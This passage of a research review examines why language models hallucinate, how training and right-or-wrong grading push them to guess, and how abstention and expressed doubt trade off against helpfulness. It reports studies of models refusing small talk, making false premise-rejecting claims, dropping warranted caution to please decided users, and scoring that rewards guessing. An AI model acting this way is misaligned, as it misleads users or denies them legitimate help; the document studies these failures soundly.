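However, all the TriviaQA questions had answers, and Lim and colleagues didn't check whether the models' original answers were correct. Many of the abstentions were therefore probably needless, and some were false statements. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Llama replied that there was no record of any such person, and the steered Gemma called it a trick question because neither man had children. The grader counted any rejection of a question's premise as abstention, even if the premise was true. These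 replies are worse for a user than a plain "I don't know" because they make false claims.

Adding the direction also made the models withhold replies to small talk. On 50 conversational openers, abstention rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama originally answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying it was just there to help, but with steering it replied that there was no previous conversation or context. Replying to a greeting requires no factual knowledge, so the direction seems to control a general tendency to withhold answers, not just a response to missing knowledge. Subtracting the direction also made the models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

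Lim and colleagues didn't compare steering with a prompt, so their study doesn't show that steering works better. An instruction to decline every question could presumably produce abstention rates just as high.

### Missing self-knowledge and poor use of it

GPT-4o's results give a rough estimate of how much each problem contributes. When it could abstain freely in Kumaran and colleagues' test, it answered about 43 of every 100 questions, and 13 of those 43 answers were wrong. The table shows roughly how many errors it would have made if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen them in other ways. The estimates for the two confidence signals use their AUROCs and assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

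| How the 43 questions are chosen | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| At random | 16 |
| By stated confidence | about 14 |
| By GPT-4o itself | 13 |
| By token probability | about 8 |
| Perfectly | 0 |

GPT-4o avoided only two or three more errors than random choice would have. It could have avoided another five or six by making better use of its token probabilities. The token probabilities couldn't identify the remaining eight. If they were as good as they appeared on the calibration questions (AUROC 0.90), only about three errors would remain, and poor use of them would account for most of the failure.

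Some of the remaining errors don't reflect missing self-knowledge either. Multiple-choice questions encourage guessing, and a model that knows it is guessing between two plausible options still can't know which of its guesses will be right. The balance could also differ for newer models, or for questions that a model must answer in its own words.

In Moon's experiments, OLMo 3 responded weakly to a probability supplied in the prompt, which is separate evidence that it uses confidence information poorly. Prompts that make a model use its own confidence can correct some of the errors this causes.

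## How training and grading teach models to answer anyway

GPT-4o's token probabilities contained information about its likely errors, but the model mostly failed to use it when deciding whether to answer. Part of the reason may be how developers build chat models. They first produce a base model by training it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a step called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on sample replies, apply preference training and often reinforcement learning, and use test scores to compare versions. Any of these steps can push a model towards answering, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

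### Pretraining

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will make up some facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof links writing a reply to the simpler task of judging whether a given reply is valid.

Take a question about someone's birthday. The valid replies are the right date and "I don't know", and the errors are the other 364 dates. In the judging task, half of the replies come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task without further training. It labels a reply valid if it gives that reply a probability above 1/364, and otherwise labels it an error. The result is

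rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged replies − 2/364 − δ

where 2/364 is the number of valid replies divided by the number of errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The model can misjudge a reply in two ways. If it labels a wrong date valid, it gives that date a probability above 1/364. That date appears in the judging task with probability 1/728, half of 1/364, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the rate of wrong answers as to the rate of misjudged replies. If the model labels the right date an error, it gives that date a probability of at most 1/364. But a calibrated model gives its low-probability replies the same total probability as they have in the training text. The right date accounts for very little of that total, so nearly all of it must go to wrong dates. δ measures how far the model departs from this balance, and ordinary pretraining reduces it towards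 zero.

If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct. It misjudges about half of the dates, so when it writes one itself, it will almost always be wrong.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common such gaps are from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about 20% of the next birthdays from the same source will be new, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by δ, by another half a percentage point for birthdays, and by a term that shrinks as the training text grows. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this error rate, so the bound isn't much too low.

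Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which fits the bound because capitals appear over and over in the training text. But the bound doesn't explain why made-up references have been a notorious problem, since books and articles usually get several mentions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store titles poorly.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once went from 0 to 100%, the share of made-up records rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to 50%. The models' calibration also got worse, which is why the rate could stay well below 100%. The relationship also appeared in larger language models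 fine-tuned on biographies, but its strength varied too much between models to predict a particular chatbot's error rate.

Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about the facts in them and reduced its hallucination by up to 40%. This supports the theoretical claim that a base model can't be both calibrated and free of made-up facts.

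A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text very badly. Adding more admissions of ignorance to that text doesn't solve the problem, because the people who wrote them were describing gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's. Later training can move a model away from imitation, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, a point Kalai and colleagues stress in OpenAI's summary of their work.

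Web text isn't short of doubt. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted expressions of certainty and doubt in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose posts are part of a popular training collection. The figures are per million words:

| | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| Doubt, such as "It could be" | 222 | 436 |

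In answers, phrases expressing doubt were about four times as common as phrases expressing certainty, so a lack of hedges on such sites probably didn't make chatbots overconfident. But these phrases often had little to do with how much the writer knew. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering used "I think" to be polite when correcting someone. A model that imitates these posts learns when people hedge, which is a poor guide to when the model is likely to be wrong. The posts probably also contain few plain admissions of ignorance, since people who can't answer a question usually don't reply.

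The evidence about pretraining, a proof and small experiments that agree with it, explains why base models make things up but not why chatbots sound so sure. A calibrated base model that makes up a birthday gives the date a low probability, so the uncertainty is still visible in the model's probabilities.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about an obscure person's birthday with the correct date. If the model already knows the date, the example only shows it how to reply. If it doesn't, the example trains it to state a date it has no basis for, and it may learn to do the same for other people.

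According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned new facts more slowly than facts that fitted what they already knew, and that learning the new facts could make them hallucinate more about the old ones.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They asked a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, each question several times with different sample questions in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts left out of the training.

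The model first learned the format, and its accuracy on the left-out facts reached 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. A second copy, fine-tuned only on known facts, stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly damage old ones that the model represents in a similar way. They taught a model facts about invented places. Learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, but learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece did not. Even a million new facts about such code-like names caused almost no forgetting. If the model had simply learned to answer whether or not it knew, the kind of name shouldn't have mattered much.

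This is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence about abstention. The researchers count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. They don't test whether the model becomes less willing to admit ignorance of things it never knew, so it could still have learned to answer anyway.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that gives some support for such a habit. When fine-tuned models couldn't answer a question, they imitated the replies to unknown questions in their fine-tuning data. If those replies were confident dates, the model would produce confident dates too. On this account, "I don't know" would carry over in the same way.

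Fine-tuning on more ordinary data also caused less forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below where it started. When they added a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions, its accuracy ended 3.1 points above the starting level.

### Preference training

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that chat models rarely express doubt, and traced this partly to people's ratings. They examined four collections of paired texts, with one text in each pair marked as better. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters preferred plain statements to expressions of either doubt or certainty, and readers trust plain statements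 about as much as confident ones.

The difference is small, and some of it may be reasonable. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so raters might have rejected them for being wrong. Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on these collections to imitate raters' judgments. They gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a reply, so there was no answer that could be wrong. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. A language model trained to maximize this reward model's scores would soon stop hedging. But this is one reward model from 2023, and the ones that companies use now may behave differently.

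In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned version expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version with preference training expressed certainty more often, as expected. These versions may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

Training on rewards can also make a model's token probabilities too high, even if raters have no feelings about hedging. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain this by comparing what the two kinds of training optimize. Suppose that on a certain type of question, one of two candidate answers is right 60% of the time, and the model gives it with probability q. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning minimize

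−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model's probability matches the facts. Reinforcement learning with one point for a correct answer maximizes

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns most by always giving the likelier answer, and its token probabilities then no longer show that the answer is wrong 40% of the time. In practice, developers usually limit how far this goes by penalizing large changes to the model.

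Moon tested models from four openly published training recipes after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by 0.093 between the two stages, while accuracy barely changed.

Most of this looks like a uniform stretching of the probabilities. Moon undid it with temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. This brought calibration error to within about 0.015 of its earlier value, and the AUROC rose or fell by at most 0.016. Preference training had made the models more confident overall but hardly any worse at ranking their answers. Keeping the same 90% cut-off would let more errors through, but a higher one could fix this. Moon's four recipes share much of their data, so they aren't four independent tests.

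Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report a far bigger change between base models and finished chat models. They asked five pairs of models roughly 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Confident answers that are wrong, base | Same, chat |
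|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common in chat models. Confident correct answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose less, by a factor of about three to ten. That increase still makes token probabilities much less reliable for deciding which answers to trust.

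Huang and colleagues mainly blame the changes that training makes to a model's parameters, but their own figures suggest that the chat format matters at least as much. In a separate comparison of three pairs of base and chat models, giving the chat models the same plain prompts as the base models removed 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for a LLaMA model. Even with plain prompts, the chat models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the parameter changes still had a clear effect. The chat format may contribute by leading models to reply in longer sentences, whose predictable words would raise the average probability.

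Huang and colleagues found that a defensive prompt and four other methods applied after training each removed at most about 8% of these errors when the model had to keep at least 97% of its correct answers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make confidence less useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems. The fine-tuned version learned from a larger model's correct solutions. The reinforcement learning version was rewarded for each correct answer. The third version wrote its own solutions and learned from the larger model's predictions for each word, a method called distillation here.

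The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities before the model began to reason, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They also measured it over each finished solution. For that test, the model solved every problem many times, and the researchers took a majority vote over either all the solutions or the most confident 10%.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote over all | Accuracy, vote over most confident 10% |
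|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident early in a solution on problems it would fail. Once it had finished a solution, though, its confidence was the most useful of the four. Whether reinforcement learning damaged the model's confidence therefore depends on when you measure it.

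An AUROC far below 0.5 still carries information, because the confidence scores can be reversed. On the largest set of problems, the reinforcement learning version scored 0.255. Reversing its confidence would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled version's 0.734. A developer with labelled examples could make this correction, but a model that abstained whenever its early confidence was low would tend to decline problems it would have solved. The study covers only maths and doesn't test whether the models would say "I don't know", so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects abstention on factual questions. AbstentionBench, which did test abstention, found that two models abstained less after reasoning training.

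Together, these studies provide fairly good evidence that preference training raises confidence, at least in small open models, but much weaker evidence that it makes models worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Developers need scores to choose between versions of a model, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule a model should never abstain, however unsure it is. Suppose there are n possible answers and at least one is correct. Their chances of being correct then add up to at least 1, so the most likely one has at least a 1/n chance. Giving that answer earns at least 1/n points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

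Two OpenAI models show how this distorts a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both the SimpleQA questions without mentioning any scoring rule:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini gave 4.6 fewer correct answers but 56 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of the credit for a correct one. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%. It was less accurate in the first test because it abstained more often, not because it knew less.

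In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known tests from four leaderboards to find out how common such scoring is. The tests included GPQA, the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no real credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grader is supposed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly made-up answer.

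One of these tests checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, not whether it recalls facts, so abstaining would make little sense there. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but separately, so it doesn't affect the accuracy score. Even so, the review shows that a developer who wanted to do well on the main leaderboards in 2025 had almost nothing to gain from teaching a model to abstain.

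Kalai and colleagues then tested whether ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a method that works. In this method, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The table shows the results for four models on SimpleQA. The percentages are for questions with no stated scoring rule, and those for wrong answers were calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show the score when the prompt includes a rubric equivalent to losing one point for an error.

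| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check | Score with rubric | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check prevented far more wrong answers than correct ones. For GPT-5, it prevented about 30 wrong answers and seven correct ones per 100 questions. But all four models would have scored 3 to 13 points lower on an accuracy leaderboard. When the prompt included the rubric, the check raised every score.

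Most of the gain comes from the penalty itself. If the graders had deducted a point for each error without telling the models, the check would still have raised all four scores by at least as much. Stating the rule lets graders use the same test to ask for a best guess as well. When Kalai and colleagues told the models never to abstain, a different version of the check, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains, raised accuracy by one or two points.

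### How much grading explains

The proof is beyond dispute, but it is about scores, and developers don't have to train on the same scores that leaderboards publish. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy than o4-mini. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. So companies can resist the pressure, and sometimes do. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how much leaderboards matter inside a company, but they give no evidence on this.)

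Other training can also repair some of the damage. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions and on judging its own answers. Its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. They trained and tested it on the same seven kinds of task, so the gain may not carry over to others. Huang and colleagues changed preference training, which usually keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, by limiting that gap. With repeated training on the same data, this cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with the usual method. Neither result is about saying "I don't know", but both show that training after pretraining doesn't have to make models overconfident.

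Incentives are also weak evidence of what a particular model has learned. Kalai and colleagues showed which model or method a scoreboard would favour, but they didn't train any models or show that scoreboards made GPT-5 or Grok 4 guess. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without a penalty for errors and compare their behaviour.

When the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, the frontier models abstained more but still answered too often. The grading explanation accounts for this only partly. If models guessed only because they treat every question as an exam without penalties, stating a penalty should stop them. Perhaps training has made them so likely to guess that a change in the rules doesn't undo it. Or perhaps the models can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, and a change in grading wouldn't by itself enable them to do so.

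Users rarely state a threshold, so a model also needs a sensible default. A stated rubric can hide differences in that default. When told never to abstain, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were within two points on accuracy and gave almost the same number of wrong answers. Someone who asked the same questions without any instructions would get a wrong answer 77% of the time from one and 21% of the time from the other. A test that states its scoring rule can show whether a model adjusts to that rule, but only a test that penalizes errors without telling the model can show what ordinary users will get.

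## What admitting ignorance costs in helpfulness

When GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions, it avoided about ten errors for each correct answer it withheld, a trade-off most people would probably accept. The trade-off was much worse for LLaMA2-Chat-13B with the permission prompt on TriviaQA, where it lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided.

Better selectivity improves the exchange, but whether it is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error does.

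### Trivia and drug doses

The table shows a hypothetical model that can answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its d′ is 1.5, about the same as that of the best fine-tuned variants on TriviaQA, and its developer can make it more cautious by moving the cut-off for abstaining. The last two rows show a more selective model with a d′ of 2.5.

A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A wrong answer in a pub quiz loses only 0.2 points because little depends on it, while a wrong drug dose in a hospital loses 100.

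| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Quiz score | Dose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 700 | 300 | 0 | 640 | −29,300 |
| Cautious | 525 | 61 | 414 | 513 | −5,575 |
| Very cautious | 140 | 3 | 857 | 139 | −160 |
| Cautious, more selective | 525 | 10 | 465 | 523 | −475 |
| Very cautious, more selective | 280 | 1 | 719 | 280 | 180 |

The version that answers everything is the best choice for the quiz but by far the worst for drug doses. More caution helps with the doses, but even the very cautious version scores below 0, so the hospital would do better not to use it. The developer would have to move the cut-off until the model answered only about 55 of the 1,000 questions to get a score just above 0. The more selective model can answer 280 and still be worth using.

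The example assumes no penalty for abstaining. That is reasonable for a nurse who can look the dose up in a minute, but less so for someone with no other source. If an abstention loses 0.2 points and a wrong answer loses 1, the model should answer when it is more than 40% sure, rather than 50%.

### Hallucination rates of current models

Real models differ much as the versions in the table do. On AA-Omniscience in late 2025, GPT-5 gave more correct answers than Claude 4.5 Haiku but also many more wrong ones. GPT-5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Otherwise Claude 4.5 Haiku is better, although both score below 0 when each wrong answer loses one point.

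Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or got only partly right. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

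These rates have to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to get wrong. The last two columns show how accurate each of the other models would have to be to match Gemini 4 Argon's score if Gemini 4 Argon answered half of the questions correctly (an invented figure).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy needed, error loses 1 point | Accuracy needed, error loses 9 points |
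|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 53% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 67% | 89% |

A 17-point lead in accuracy would make up for GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing if errors mattered little, but the model would need a 39-point lead if they mattered a lot.

Another weakness of the hallucination rate is that a model can lower it by withholding correct answers. The rate is the share of questions without a correct answer that the model answers wrongly. If a model answers 60 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, its rate is 100%. If it then declines 30 of the questions it used to get right, 70 questions lack a correct answer and 40 of those have wrong ones, so the rate falls to 57%. Users lose 30 correct answers and still get the same 40 wrong ones. The prudence score avoids this flaw by leaving out questions that the model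 could answer before.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks a confident correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer.

The ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't show how far apart they are, so it can't determine when a model should answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point if flat and 0.8 if hedged, abstaining is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −1 if hedged and −3 if flat. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, a flat answer scores 4p − 3 on average and a hedged one scores 1.8p − 1. The model should answer flatly when it is more than 91% sure, hedge between 56% and 91%, and abstain below that. Without the option of hedging, it would have to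 abstain whenever it was less than 75% sure. Other values in the same order could give quite different thresholds.

One pair of examples in the document tests whether a model admits uncertainty only when it should. Both ask for the MD5 hash of a word. MD5 is a standard procedure that converts any text into a string of 32 characters, which a model can hardly work out without a tool. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so OpenAI wants the model to state it, and treats "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that can do the calculation. The questions are otherwise identical, so the model can handle both only if it recognizes which result it has memorized.

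OpenAI also asked for more explicit doubt when an error could cause serious harm, as in the drug dose example. By default, it wanted models to express doubt in ordinary language and give percentages only when asked. A user who wants to apply their own cut-off therefore has to ask for a number.

OpenAI has since revised the document twice. An August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance meant for models that didn't reason before answering, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about a model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*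 (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic published its equivalent, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Conveying too little confidence therefore counts as a failure of honesty as well as of helpfulness. So does being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone, which the company calls epistemic cowardice.

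Anthropic also says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. The faults it lists include needless caveats, wishy-washy answers, and poor replies to medical or legal questions caused by excessive caution. Neither its document nor OpenAI's sets a confidence threshold, such as how sure Claude or GPT should be before naming a dose.

Both companies also hear from users who dislike caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback. Removing a caveat helps if the answer was right, but does harm if the caveat was the only sign that the answer might be wrong. OpenAI also reported that the new version was more accurate, but its announcement gave no figures.

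Writing down a norm doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec as a whole 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they are only a loose guide to how well the models express uncertainty.

### How people react to expressed doubt

Hedging a wrong answer does less harm than stating it flatly only if readers notice the hedge and act on it. Participants in the small study by Zhou and colleagues did, and usually chose to look the answer up. But they saw only the opening words of each reply, not the answer itself.

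In a larger experiment for *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's replies expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

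Users can benefit from a reply that makes them trust the model less. This is awkward for a company that judges its product by user satisfaction, because the version people like and trust most may not help them most.

Expressed doubt is most useful when it reflects how likely the model is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate overall, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

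### When a request for help suppresses caution

A model may also express doubt in one setting but not in another. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes a test of this with four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models read six cases in which companies that adopted AI seemed to do better, but the evidence couldn't show that AI was the reason. In one, a firm cut its report-writing time by 40%, but it had also changed its workflow.

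Each model received each case with two different requests. The academic request was to examine the data logically "from the perspective of causal relationships". The practical request was for management advice that the user could present at a meeting. Another model then graded every reply from 0 to 3. A reply counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as the change in workflow. A vague warning such as "please consider carefully" scored only 1.

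In a second experiment, the models answered the practical request again and then received a follow-up message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of cautious replies.

| Model | Academic request | Practical request | Practical request, second experiment | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
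| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all of the caution under the practical request came from one case, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" and 34 of 40 replies were cautious. In the other five cases, the user asked for a recommendation or for help justifying one, and only one of 200 replies was cautious. The models left out their doubts when the user appeared to have decided already, so the business setting doesn't seem to be the problem.

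The follow-up contained no information about the cases, so the models must already have been able to spot the weaknesses. The study attributes their silence to a pull towards helpfulness, but at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The academic request and the follow-up both mention causal relationships, which the grader was looking for, and the practical request doesn't. The results show that the models rarely volunteer this kind of doubt, but not how much the pull towards helpfulness contributes. An academic request that never mentioned causes would have been a better comparison.

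All six cases had weak evidence, so the study also doesn't show whether the follow-up makes models too cautious. A model that listed possible confounders even for a well-run experiment would have scored just as well. The prompts were all in Japanese and about companies adopting AI. The grader, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the models under test. The author checked 50 of the grades it gave its own replies and agreed with 90% of them.

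The models could find the problem by rereading the text, as they could with questions that have something missing, so the follow-up's success is only weak evidence that it would work for ordinary gaps in their knowledge.

### Partial answers and clarifying questions

A model that can't fully answer a question can often do something more useful than decline. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pills are for. OpenAI wanted the model to explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI counted both a bare "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pills are ibuprofen as violations.

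A clarifying question works here, as it does for the dog whose weight the user forgot to mention, because the user can supply the missing information. It doesn't work for Adam Kalai's birthday, since someone who asks for the date presumably doesn't know it. The model could instead search the web, if it has the tools, or suggest where to look.

Clarifying questions also take up the user's time. If a user asked about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI preferred the model to assume they meant Rochester, New York, state that assumption and answer, because a wrong guess is easy to correct. If a message might go to the wrong person, OpenAI wanted the model to consider that a mistake would do much more harm.

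A model can also give a less precise answer that is more likely to be right. Even a blind guess at the season of Kalai's birthday is right one time in four, far more often than a guess at the exact date. With some vague information, the model might assign an 80% probability to autumn but only 2% to any particular date. OpenAI gives the example of the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, for which it accepted "over 100" or a range of 100 to 150, but not exactly 127. However, a range can be so wide that it is almost certainly right but useless.

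Most scoring methods give a model no credit for narrowing an answer down. They count an answer like "probably in autumn" as either wrong or an abstention.

In *HonestLLM* (2024), Gao, Wu and colleagues tried to measure honesty and helpfulness together. Their dataset, HoneSet, contains 930 requests that a language model without tools can't properly fulfil. Some require live information, such as whether tickets for tomorrow's trip are in order. Others are based on a false premise, such as a question about how to charge a phone by photosynthesis.

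In their prompting method, the model first answers as usual and is then prompted to describe anything about the request that confuses it. Finally, it receives the request, its first answer and its list of doubts, with instructions to write a new reply that states its limitations and still offers useful guidance, such as recommending a calculator for a difficult sum.

A language model judged whether the replies were honest. With the new method, the share of honest replies rose from 43.0% to 83.7% for Llama2-7b and from 60.6% to 87.1% for Llama3-70b, and it reached 100% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The judge also scored replies from 1 to 10 for how well they explained the problem and helped the user to solve it. These are some of the average scores:

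| Model | Ordinary reply | Revised reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama2-7b | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Llama3-70b | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

The gains were less clear when the judge compared the two replies side by side. For Llama2-7b, it preferred the revised reply in only 40.1% of cases. The method also made the models write about 174 more tokens per request on average. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the revised replies, honesty rose further, but one general measure of reply quality fell by 5%.

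The results show that a model can admit ignorance and still give useful help. But HoneSet contains only requests that the models couldn't fulfil, so the results don't show whether the method worsens answers that were already good. A prompt that added a disclaimer to every reply might score well on HoneSet but be maddening in daily use. Many of the requests are also no longer impossible, because chatbots can now search the web and run programs.

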